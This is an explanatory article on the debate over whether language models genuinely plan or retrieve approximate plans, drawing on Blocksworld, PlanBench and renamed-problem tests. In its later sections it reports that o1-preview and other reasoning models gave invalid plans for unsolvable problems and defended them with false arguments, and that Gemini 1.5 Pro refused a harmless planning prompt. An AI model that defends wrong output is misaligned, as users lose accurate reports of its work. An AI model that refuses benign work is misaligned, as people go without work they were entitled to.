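# Do language models plan, or do they retrieve approximate plans?

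## What is the difference between planning and retrieving a plan?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It produces an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far and predicting again. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether such models can plan, meaning work out a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and the best-known sceptic, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that the models piece together plausible plans from their training text, and calls this approximate retrieval. By contrast, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026)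 that the newest models match purpose-built planning software, and conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling".

The models behind that second claim are mostly reasoning models. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that end well), to write out their working at length before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens on a single problem. A reasoning model can try a course of action in the trace and then drop it. A model that answers directly has to commit to the first action of its plan immediately, so it has to do any thinking about later actions inside the network.

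### Planning problems and valid plans

Both sides take their definitions from automated planning, a field much older than language models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning problem as a tuple $\langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states of some small world, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state, but is undefined where the rules forbid the action. $s_0$ is the starting state, and $G$ is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

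A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. A simple program can check it by starting at $s_0$ and computing $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ for each action in turn. The plan is valid if every action is allowed in the state where it is taken and the last state, $s_T$, lies in $G$. The check doesn't depend on where the plan came from.

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Here is the action of lifting one block off another:

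```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (on ?top ?below) (clear ?top) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (clear ?below)
               (not (on ?top ?below)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The English words don't affect any of this. A classical planner, a program that finds plans by explicitly searching through states, would treat the action the same way if it were called "xq7".

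Fast Downward, the planner from Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), searches forward from the starting state. It generates the states that the allowed actions lead to, estimates each one's distance from the goal (the heuristic), and explores the most promising first. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a later system that also uses landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. The system steers towards states where many landmarks have already come true.

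Finding a shortest plan can be far harder than finding any valid plan. In the block-stacking world that most of this debate uses, a valid plan is easy to find. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding a shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the number of blocks grows. Most tests of language models require only a valid plan.

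### One problem, worked through

That world, Blocksworld, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand has four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, put down a block on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. It can take only a clear block, one with nothing on top of it, and can stack only onto a clear block.

Take three blocks. C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. This plan is valid:

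| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C in the hand; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B in the hand; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A in the hand; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No plan is shorter. All three blocks have to change place, and each change of place takes two actions.

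This problem is called the Sussman anomaly. Gupta and Nau credit Allen Brown with proposing it and Gerald Sussman with making it well known. It was awkward for early 1970s planners that split a goal into parts and handled them one at a time. If such a planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. But now A is on top of B, so the hand cannot move B onto C. The planner has to lift A off again, undoing the part it had finished. If it then puts A on the table, moves B onto C and restacks A, it takes ten actions in total instead of six.

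Starting with "B on C" looks better but goes wrong sooner. B and C are both clear, so it takes only two actions. The result is a single tower with B on C and C on A, which puts A at the bottom when it has to end up on top. The only way to continue is to take B off C. Each part of the goal is trivial by itself, but achieving one part gets in the way of the other.

### Three routes to the same six actions

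A planner that searches can solve this problem without any insight into blocks. In the starting state the rules allow two actions, "unstack C from A" and "pick up B". Following both, then every action that each of them allows, and so on, leads to three new states after two actions, three more after three, then five, four and four after the next three. The goal is among the last four, and no state is farther from the start. Including the start, that makes 22 states, which is every state that three blocks and a hand can be in. Exhaustive search soon becomes hopeless with more blocks, since ten have nearly 59 million arrangements, even leaving out the states in which the hand holds something. A heuristic is supposed to reduce the search, though a crude one can mislead. One that counted finished parts of the goal would rank the B-on-C-on-A tower (one part done) above three blocks on the table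 (none done). A search can recover from this mistake because it keeps the other state on its list and can go back to it.

Another way to produce a plan is to adapt an existing one. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the model a solved example before each new problem. In one example, a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is the reverse. The printed solution is to unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on blue. If blue is C and orange is A, these four actions turn "C on A" into "A on C", which is close to what the three-block problem needs. Keeping the first two actions, inserting "pick up B" and "stack B on C" after them, and changing the last action so that A goes onto B gives the plan in the table.

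The insertion has to go in the right place, however. If someone changed the last action to "stack A on B" and then added the two B actions at the end, every line of the plan would look sensible, but it would fail at the fifth step because A would be on B. Kambhampati worked on this problem long before language models. PRIAR, the system that Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) describe in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, stored with each old plan a record of which step supplied the conditions for which later step. Given a new problem, it matched the old objects to the new ones, found the conditions that no longer held, removed the steps that were no longer needed and used an ordinary planner to fill the gaps. Kambhampati and Hendler contrast this with systems such as CHEF, which patched old plans by rules of thumb without tracking those dependencies and relied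 on a simulator to catch the errors.

Retrieving a plan and planning overlap, because adapting an old plan correctly takes some of the same work as making a new one, and may take more. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) shows that reusing a plan is not guaranteed to take less computation than planning from scratch, and that requiring as much of the old plan as possible to be kept can make an easy problem hard. The sceptics claim that language models adapt old plans without anything to ensure that the result still works.

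The last route is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which involves neither search nor a stored plan. In the example, A and B are already on the table, so C goes down, B goes onto C and A goes onto B, using the same six actions as before.

This rule solves every solvable Blocksworld problem. The existing towers can always be unstacked from the top down, and once every block is on the table, nothing prevents building the goal towers. Gupta and Nau show that the rule needs at most two moves per block (four actions, in the version with a hand) and that the time to write out the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. If the rule leaves alone the blocks that are already in their final position, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, as Gupta and Nau (1991) had noted in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*.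 Following the rule never requires comparing two courses of action and choosing the better one.

The planner has to make choices only when the plan must be as short as possible. Suppose A is above C in one tower and D is above E in another, and the goal is to have A above E and D above C. Either A or D has to go on the table temporarily. When many of these deadlocks overlap, putting one well-chosen block on the table may resolve several at once. The shortest plan is hard to find because the planner has to find the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all.

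A valid Blocksworld plan therefore reveals very little about the process that made it. In one *PlanBench* problem, for example, red was on blue, yellow was on orange, and the goal was to have orange on red. Four actions are enough because red can stay where it is, but GPT-4 gave six, first moving red to the table. The table rule would produce this plan, but so might a search that stopped at the first plan it found, or a model imitating the solved example, where the blocks also go to the table before any building starts. Reasoning traces provide slightly more evidence. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often adopts the table rule explicitly in its traces for Blocksworld.

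Blocksworld is also weak evidence of planning because it is so familiar. It has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s, according to Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World*, and a model's web training data almost certainly includes both the table rule (put every block on the table, then build the stacks from the bottom up) and the Sussman anomaly with its solution. In the general case, even deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems thought to be harder than the NP-complete ones, so there is almost certainly no quick rule that solves every planning problem the way the table rule solves Blocksworld. Valid plans across many unfamiliar domains are much better evidence than valid Blocksworld plans, though a domain can have a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

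### What "genuinely plans" can mean

People who ask whether a language model genuinely plans have at least three different things in mind.

In the plainest sense, a model plans if it produces valid plans for problems it has not seen. Corrêa and colleagues use this definition. They generated new problems, ran every answer through a validator and counted the valid plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also define planning by behaviour but add requirements, including that a model recognise when a problem has no solution. The inner workings are irrelevant in this sense, so a ten-line program that applies the table rule can plan, though only for problems about blocks.

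Others mean that the model searches: it generates alternative courses of action, evaluates them and chooses one. This is closer to what Kambhampati denies. In the 2024 essay, he sets aside correct answers that come from memory and pattern-finding, and requires "principled reasoning", which he links both to search or inference and to an ability to establish that the answer is right. A method can meet one of these requirements without the other. The table rule carries a guarantee but involves no search, while a chess player who weighs five moves and picks a losing one has searched without a guarantee. A reasoning model that tries out actions in its trace and sometimes ends with an illegal plan would also be searching without a guarantee.

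In the third meaning, a model plans if, while writing an early step, it already has an internal representation of something that comes later, and that representation shapes the early step. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, study this in very small cases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" rather than "a" if "accountant" is coming, so they look for an internal representation of "accountant" that causes the model to write "an". In the block problem, the equivalent would be a representation of "B on C" that is active while the model writes "unstack C from A", and whose removal would change that line. Hanna and Ameisen criticize most earlier work in this area for looking for signs of a goal inside the model rather than for reasoning towards the goal. A representation of "accountant" also doesn't imply that the model weighed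 alternatives, and a model that has one may still be very bad at restacking blocks.

The two sides of the dispute often argue about different items on this list. Corrêa and colleagues can be right that the newest models produce valid plans for new problems even if Kambhampati is right that nobody has shown that the models search for them. The two claims are still connected, because much of the case for doubting that models search rested on low scores, especially on how far GPT-4's scores fell when researchers changed the names in a problem but not its structure. High scores on such problems would remove that evidence, but they would not show how the model found its plans.

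## Why do sceptics say that language models retrieve plans?

Kambhampati thinks of a language model as a huge external memory because it learns by predicting human writing. He calls this memory "non-veridical", meaning that its output may be false. Unlike a database, which returns stored records unchanged, a language model rebuilds its answer word by word from statistical patterns, so it can't be relied on to repeat even a text it saw in training. In his view, the models' inventiveness and their errors both come from mixing and matching, which sometimes happens to produce a correct answer.

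To explain how a model could produce plans for new problems from memory, Kambhampati separates the knowledge that planning requires (which actions exist, what they do, how people usually go about things) from the ability to assemble that knowledge so that no step interferes with another. The web is full of the knowledge. Someone who asks for a wedding plan may never notice that the assembly is missing, because they resolve conflicts between the steps themselves. The Sussman anomaly, by contrast, is almost entirely a problem of assembly.

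In a talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati described a test of this idea. His group re-marked GPT-4's plans while ignoring the preconditions of actions and any facts that actions make false, so that steps could no longer interfere with each other. About a quarter of the plans then failed to reach the goal, whereas under the real rules GPT-4 failed on about two thirds of Blocksworld problems and did worse in other domains. GPT-4 seems to have picked out roughly the relevant actions without being able to fit them together.

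The talk also covers tests of ReAct on household tasks in a text-based game. In ReAct, a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. A version of GPT-3.5 completed 54% of the tasks when the prompt contained solved examples of the same kind of task. When all the examples were of a different kind, such as heating an object instead of cleaning it, the rate fell to 5.2%. This drop is expected if the model retrieves plans, but it might also occur if the model plans weakly and irrelevant examples confuse it.

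Retrieval here includes picking up patterns as well as recalling particular texts. Kambhampati's example is random 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. As the number of conditions per variable rises, the puzzles switch sharply from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one. A learner that saw enough of these puzzles could score very well by counting conditions and variables, without solving any of them.

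### Fine-tuning and Clever Hans

Kambhampati thinks that training a model further on solved planning problems (fine-tuning) can't show that it plans. His group prepared 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, held back a fifth for validation and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest. It then solved 122 of 600 test problems, about 20%. He accepts that more data might raise the score, but says this would only turn a planning task into a memory task, much as a job candidate who has already heard "Why are manhole covers round?" can recall the answer instead of working it out.

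Training on solutions doesn't establish that a model retrieves plans, because the model might have learned a procedure, such as the table rule, instead of a store of examples. Only a model with the procedure should cope with more blocks than it saw in training, so a model's score on familiar sizes doesn't show which it learned.

His worry about prompting is easier to accept. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious movements. Similarly, a person who knows the right answer can keep prompting a model until it gets there. Suppose a model produces a valid plan one time in three, about GPT-4's rate on Blocksworld, and its attempts are independent. If the person says "try again" after every wrong plan and stops at the first right one, the chance of success within five attempts is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%. The gain comes entirely from the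 person's selection, so it would disappear if they didn't know the answer.

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati made this charge against chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps. The charge doesn't really fit, since a person can write such a prompt before seeing any answer. In the 2024 version of the essay, he directs it at repeated human prompting instead.

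### The argument from computation

Kambhampati also has an argument that needs no experiments. It appears briefly in Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, and at more length in the talk. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. To produce a token, a model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The work depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, but not on how hard the question is.
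2. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. A problem with $k$ yes-or-no facts can have $2^k$ states, and its shortest plan can take as many as $2^k - 1$ actions. With 20 facts that is over a million.
3. A model that immediately answers "yes, there is a plan" or "no, there isn't" therefore does as much work on a trivial problem as on a fiendish one of the same length.
4. So it can't be working out the answer in general. It is guessing, with no guarantee.

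This argument is right for one-token answers. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results that link transformers, the type of network behind these models, to TC0, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. PSPACE-complete problems are far harder than any problem a fixed transformer can decide in one step.

But models rarely answer in one token. A model that writes $T$ tokens before answering goes through its layers $T$ times, and it can read back what it has written, so the text serves as working memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit of 65,536 tokens allows tens of thousands of times as much work as an immediate answer. The bound is then much looser, though a trace of that length still could not list a million actions one by one.

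Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote, saying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That point is fair when a person writes helpful steps into the prompt, but it is weaker for a reasoning model, which writes the steps itself.

PSPACE-completeness also describes the hardest planning problems, so it implies little about any particular one. Fast Downward can't solve every planning problem in a reasonable time either, and nobody concludes that it doesn't plan. The difference that matters to Kambhampati is that Fast Downward returns no plan when it runs out of time, whereas a model may return something that looks like one. Complexity theory also doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed to restack five blocks, because the table rule solves such problems quickly.

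Kambhampati himself holds that a problem's complexity doesn't affect a model's ability to guess the answer. If so, the argument from complexity can't predict which problems a model will get wrong, and the case for retrieval has to rest on experiments.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Checking a plan is usually far less work than finding one, so many researchers hoped that a model could improve its plans by criticising them. Kambhampati thinks this reasoning applies a fact about algorithms to something that isn't running one. If a model retrieves a plausible plan, it will also retrieve a plausible verdict on it, and there is no reason to expect the verdict to be more reliable than the plan.

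His group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct colouring and moved on to a wrong one.

The results for planning were more mixed than the 2024 essay suggests. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from Kambhampati's group in which self-criticism raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 40% to 55%, while an external checker raised it to 87%.

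Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then got much larger gains with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro received 16 solved examples and wrote a plan. It then checked the plan and, if it found a fault, tried again using the failed plan and the criticism, for up to ten rounds. A validator scored the final plans but gave no feedback during the rounds. On *PlanBench*'s Blocksworld problems, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five checks. With a perfect checker, it reached 91.5%.

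Most of the gain came from telling the model how to check. The instructions were to look up each action's preconditions, verify that they held, then apply the action and write down the resulting state. This is the simple checking program for valid plans, carried out in words. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the instructions one after another, on a separate set of problems with three to seven blocks:

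| What the checking prompt contained | Accuracy before self-critique | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and the step-by-step procedure | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The procedure, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only a request to verify every action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

People did supply the procedure, as a sceptic could object, but they used the same text for every problem, so it can't have leaked the answers the way Clever Hans's questioners did. This doesn't guarantee correct plans, though. The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong one, which is the worst kind of error for anyone who intends to carry out the plan.

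Sarrof and colleagues study the same question theoretically, asking whether a transformer that learns to check short plans can also check longer ones without written working. The answer depends on the domain. They call a domain well-formed if every effect of an action changes something each time the action is taken. Blocksworld is well-formed; unstacking a block, for example, always empties its old place and fills the hand. A checker can therefore tell whether the hand holds block C by counting the actions that lift C and subtracting those that release it. Transformers are good at counting, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn to check plans of any length in well-formed domains. The same holds for domains where actions never make a fact false.

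Counting fails if actions can be redundant. Suppose someone can add red balls to a bag that already has some, or remove all the red balls from a bag that has none. Whether the bag now holds a red ball depends on which action came last. For some domains of this kind, the proof predicts failure on longer plans. Domains where an action's effect depends on the current state can be harder still. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the checker has to determine whether the number of presses was odd or even.

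Sarrof and colleagues trained small models built like GPT-2 on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. As predicted, accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains, declined with length in the version with redundant actions, and was no better than chance on Lights Out. When the researchers rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for every combination of lights, which makes it well-formed, the model generalised perfectly. The claim that models of this type can't check plans is therefore too strong. However, a model trained to check plans in one domain is very different from a chatbot checking its own plans, and checking a plan is a different task from finding one.

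### LLM-Modulo

If language models can make good guesses at plans but can't guarantee that they are correct, another system can check them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this approach, called LLM-Modulo, in 2024. The model proposes a plan and a set of external critics evaluates it. Hard critics check correctness, for instance with VAL, a standard program for validating PDDL plans. Soft critics evaluate qualities such as style or fit with a user's preferences, and can themselves be language models. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller puts the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every error.

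The system outputs only plans that pass all the hard critics, so it is as sound as its critics, however poor the model is. It is not guaranteed to find a plan, because the model may never guess one that passes. The critics also need a correct description of the domain. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model can draft this description and a human expert can correct it, once per domain.

A classical planner accepts only problems that its language can express, so the sceptics do not think it is enough for the model to translate a problem into PDDL and pass it to such a planner. Separate critics can each check one aspect of a plan, such as its timing or its use of resources, and people can act as critics where no program exists. The sceptics compare this to mission planning at NASA, where different specialists each confirm that they have no objection.

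LLM-Modulo fits the retrieval view well, but its success is not much evidence about what happens inside the model. Checking a model's plans would be just as sensible if the model planned and made mistakes, and people check each other's plans too. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), also from Kambhampati's group, pairs OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with a sound verifier to improve accuracy and guarantee that any plan the system outputs is correct.

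### The revised claim for reasoning models

The sceptics had to extend their argument when reasoning models appeared. On a set of 600 Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved 97.8% and DeepSeek R1 solved 97%, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary model in the group's comparison. The reasoning models also made the first real progress on the renamed version. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the group described o1 as apparently different in kind from earlier language models. By April 2025, after DeepSeek had published how it trained R1, the group had a more sceptical account of reasoning models.

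Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, point out that R1 has the same architecture as an ordinary language model and produces each token in the same way. It differs in its reinforcement learning, during which the model makes several attempts at each question and a program, the verifier, marks the final answers. They call this "train time LLM-Modulo", because it runs LLM-Modulo's generate-and-test loop during training instead of during use. After enough rounds, the model's first guess tends to be one the verifier would accept. In their terms, training has partly compiled the verifier's signal into the generator, which turns reasoning into retrieval.

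The process needs a model that is already right some of the time, because the verifier has nothing to select if every attempt fails. Progress therefore comes in stages, with success on short problems making success on somewhat longer ones possible. The group expects accuracy to fall beyond an "inference horizon" that training has reached. They report that the 2025 models still failed on larger Blocksworld problems, and that the models generated plans for unsolvable problems and then produced arguments for those plans.

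This account also needs a role for the reasoning trace. Kambhampati and colleagues treat it as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid T + A) > \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid T),$$

and training teaches the model to produce such text. Nothing in the formula requires $A$ to make sense to a human reader. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Whether traces really work like this is a matter for experiments on the traces themselves.

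The claim has softened. In 2024 Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that language models plan. In 2025 his group wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models go beyond approximate retrieval. In July 2026 he told Quanta that approximate retrieval lies between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and that models "probably are not learning the algorithm" most of the time. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why.

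### What would refute it?

The revised claim predicts that models will produce more valid plans on familiar kinds of problem, so that improvement wouldn't refute it, and there is a risk that no result could. Suppose training compiled the verifier's signal into a model so thoroughly that it almost always produced valid plans for new problems in new domains. One could still call this retrieval, but it would be hard to say how it differed from having learned to plan. Kambhampati and colleagues even cite with approval a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part.

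The claim that models are "not learning the algorithm" can be tested if it is treated as a prediction. An algorithm such as the table rule works for any number of blocks, while compiled guesses should get worse as problems move away from the training data. A model with known training data would refute the claim most clearly if, without outside tools, it kept its accuracy on unfamiliar domains and on plans several times longer than any it had trained on. Sarrof and colleagues' small models did something like this for checking plans, at up to twice the training length. Nobody outside the companies knows what data the leading commercial models were trained on, so even an excellent score leaves room for doubt. Researchers could also refute the claim by finding a mechanism inside a network that compares alternative actions and showing that disabling it ruins the plans.

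Failures are also hard to interpret. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent, since a person who makes a mistake in a long multiplication still knows how to multiply. The sceptics need a pattern of failure that we would expect from retrieval but not from fallible planning. The best candidate is that a model solves a problem worded in familiar terms but fails the identical problem in unfamiliar ones.

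## What happened when planning problems were renamed?

Kambhampati's group started testing language models on planning in 2022. That June, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 500 Blocksworld problems, each with a solved example, and it solved three. GPT-3 did better when it only had to copy the example's plan. When the new problem was the example with the parts of its goal reordered, GPT-3 repeated the plan correctly 77% of the time. This fell to 22% when the goal also listed other facts that the same plan would make true. In one case GPT-3 wrote the four correct actions and then kept going, unstacking a red block from an orange one, although the red block had never been on it.

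These tests grew into *PlanBench*, which has 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 in Logistics, a domain where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. *PlanBench* tests whether a model can write a plan, check one, repair one after an unexpected event, and predict the state that a sequence of actions leads to. GPT-4 predicted the right state in only 191 of 600 Blocksworld cases (32%), so it often failed to track the blocks even when it didn't have to choose the actions.

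The Blocksworld problems are small, with three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 actions. Five blocks and a hand can be in only 866 states, which a program can list almost instantly. A program generates each problem in PDDL, and templates turn it into English. A parser then converts the model's answer back into PDDL actions and a validator checks them, so nobody has to judge the plan. An answer that the parser can't read counts as a failure.

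### Attack, feast, succumb and overcome

*PlanBench* includes versions of its problems with different names, because words such as "block", "truck" and "pick up" might let models draw on general knowledge instead of the rules in the prompt. Drew McDermott had introduced such renamed problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners worked on any domain.

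One version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading English words:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast |
| Put down a block | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
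| One block is on another | Craves |

Under the prompt's rules, an Attack requires "Province object, Planet object, Harmony" and makes "Pain object" true. In one problem, the starting state includes "object b craves object c" and the goal is "object c craves object b". The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. This means taking block b off block c and then putting c on b.

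A classical planner gives the same plan for the original and renamed versions of a problem, and so would a model that relied only on the rules in the prompt. A model that relied on what it had read about blocks and towers would do much worse on the renamed version, so a large drop in performance suggests that the model relies on familiar words. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares this to the wug test, in which children show that they know the plural rule by applying it to a made-up word. Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to altered mathematics problems.

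### GPT-4's results

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the original problems, Mystery Blocksworld, and a version with random strings for names. The table gives the number of valid plans out of 600, with a dash where they report no result.

| Prompt | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
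| English, no solved example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, no solved example | 106 | 3 | – |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | – |

Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 35% of the problems with the original names and only one problem with the new names. But the English prompts differ in more than their names. The original explains the rules in ordinary sentences, while the Mystery version lists the facts that each action needs and changes. The PDDL prompts allow a cleaner comparison because their format is the same under both sets of names, and GPT-4 still dropped from 106 solved problems to 3. The names clearly matter a lot, but so does the format, since switching from English to PDDL halved GPT-4's score even with the original names.

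Writing out the state after each action made almost no difference on ordinary problems, but it doubled GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld, from 26 to 54 of 600 problems. Valmeekam and colleagues don't consider this a significant improvement, and 9% is still a low score. But a doubling over that many problems is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that writing out the steps helps most when the familiar words are replaced.

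GPT-4's plans also became less useful as drafts. Valmeekam and colleagues passed them to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft until it is valid. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty one. On Mystery Blocksworld it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan, so the draft was no better than an empty plan, although it beat a random one (20.5). Feedback helped much less too. When a validator pointed out errors for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 corrected 41 of 50 failed plans on ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 on the renamed version. GPT-4 seems to have lost the ability to order actions and most of its rough sense of which ones to use.

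Newer models improved on the ordinary problems but not on the renamed ones. By September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of the 600 ordinary problems without an example, but only 5 of the renamed ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones. No ordinary language model the group tested reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld with the plain prompts, with or without a solved example. GPT-4 passed 5% only with extra help, such as a solved example with every state written out. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer, and its safety filter flagged the prompt as possibly dangerous content.

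I think this pattern is stronger evidence for the sceptics than GPT-4's drop on its own.

 If ordinary models had gradually been learning to plan, some of their progress should have carried over to the same problems under other names.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within about a week ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). It received no solved examples:

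| | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, problems solved | 587 of 600 (97.8%) | 317 of 600 (52.8%) | 224 of 600 (37.3%) |
| o1-preview, average time | 40 seconds | 83 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Fast Downward, problems solved | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Fast Downward, average time | 0.27 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0.27 seconds |

Fast Downward, the classical planner, took the same time whatever the names were. o1-preview took more than twice as long on the renamed problems as on the originals and still solved far fewer. But it solved hundreds of renamed problems, which earlier models had almost never solved without an example.

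Mystery Blocksworld had been public for over a year by then, so o1's training data might have included it. At least one of the Mystery problems the group gave o1-preview was the solved example from *PlanBench*'s own prompts. The group therefore made up new random strings, such as "u64y1a9apusmslxb" for picking up a block. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, and it can't have done so by remembering the published answers or recognising the words.

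The group also tested o1-preview on 110 longer problems with the ordinary names. These had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. The model solved 23.6% of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions, so unfamiliar names weren't its only difficulty.

To test whether o1-preview could recognise unsolvable problems, the group took 100 ordinary problems and added an impossible condition to each goal, such as having C on D as well as D on C. o1-preview recognised 27% of these as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19%, and gave a full but wrong plan for the remaining 54%. It sometimes defended these wrong plans, in one case by arguing that A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. In 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that four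 other models recognised fewer than 10% of unsolvable tasks, though these models almost never gave up on solvable ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 as an "approximate reasoner" rather than a retriever, and argued that evaluations should now consider cost and guarantees. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while the classical planner Fast Downward was practically free and always right. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) add that spending the same money on other kinds of extra computation can work just as well. These are good reasons to use a classical planner where one is available, but they don't help determine how o1 finds its plans.

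### Does a drop show retrieval?

Renaming is supposed to remove only familiarity, but it may also make a problem harder in other ways. "Attack", "pain" and "harmony" have meanings that a model has to ignore. Random strings have no such meanings, so they should be easier if misleading words are the main difficulty. Both GPT-4 and o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words. But random strings also require a model to reproduce sixteen arbitrary characters where it would otherwise write a word.

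*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) avoids both difficulties by using short, neutral names such as "pred7" and "act3" and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. However, its renamed domain file still begins with a comment that identifies it as a blocks domain, which gives the model a strong hint. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) instead searches for the names that damage a model's planning most. A model's score depends on which names the researchers pick, so no single renamed test can measure how much the model relies on familiar words.

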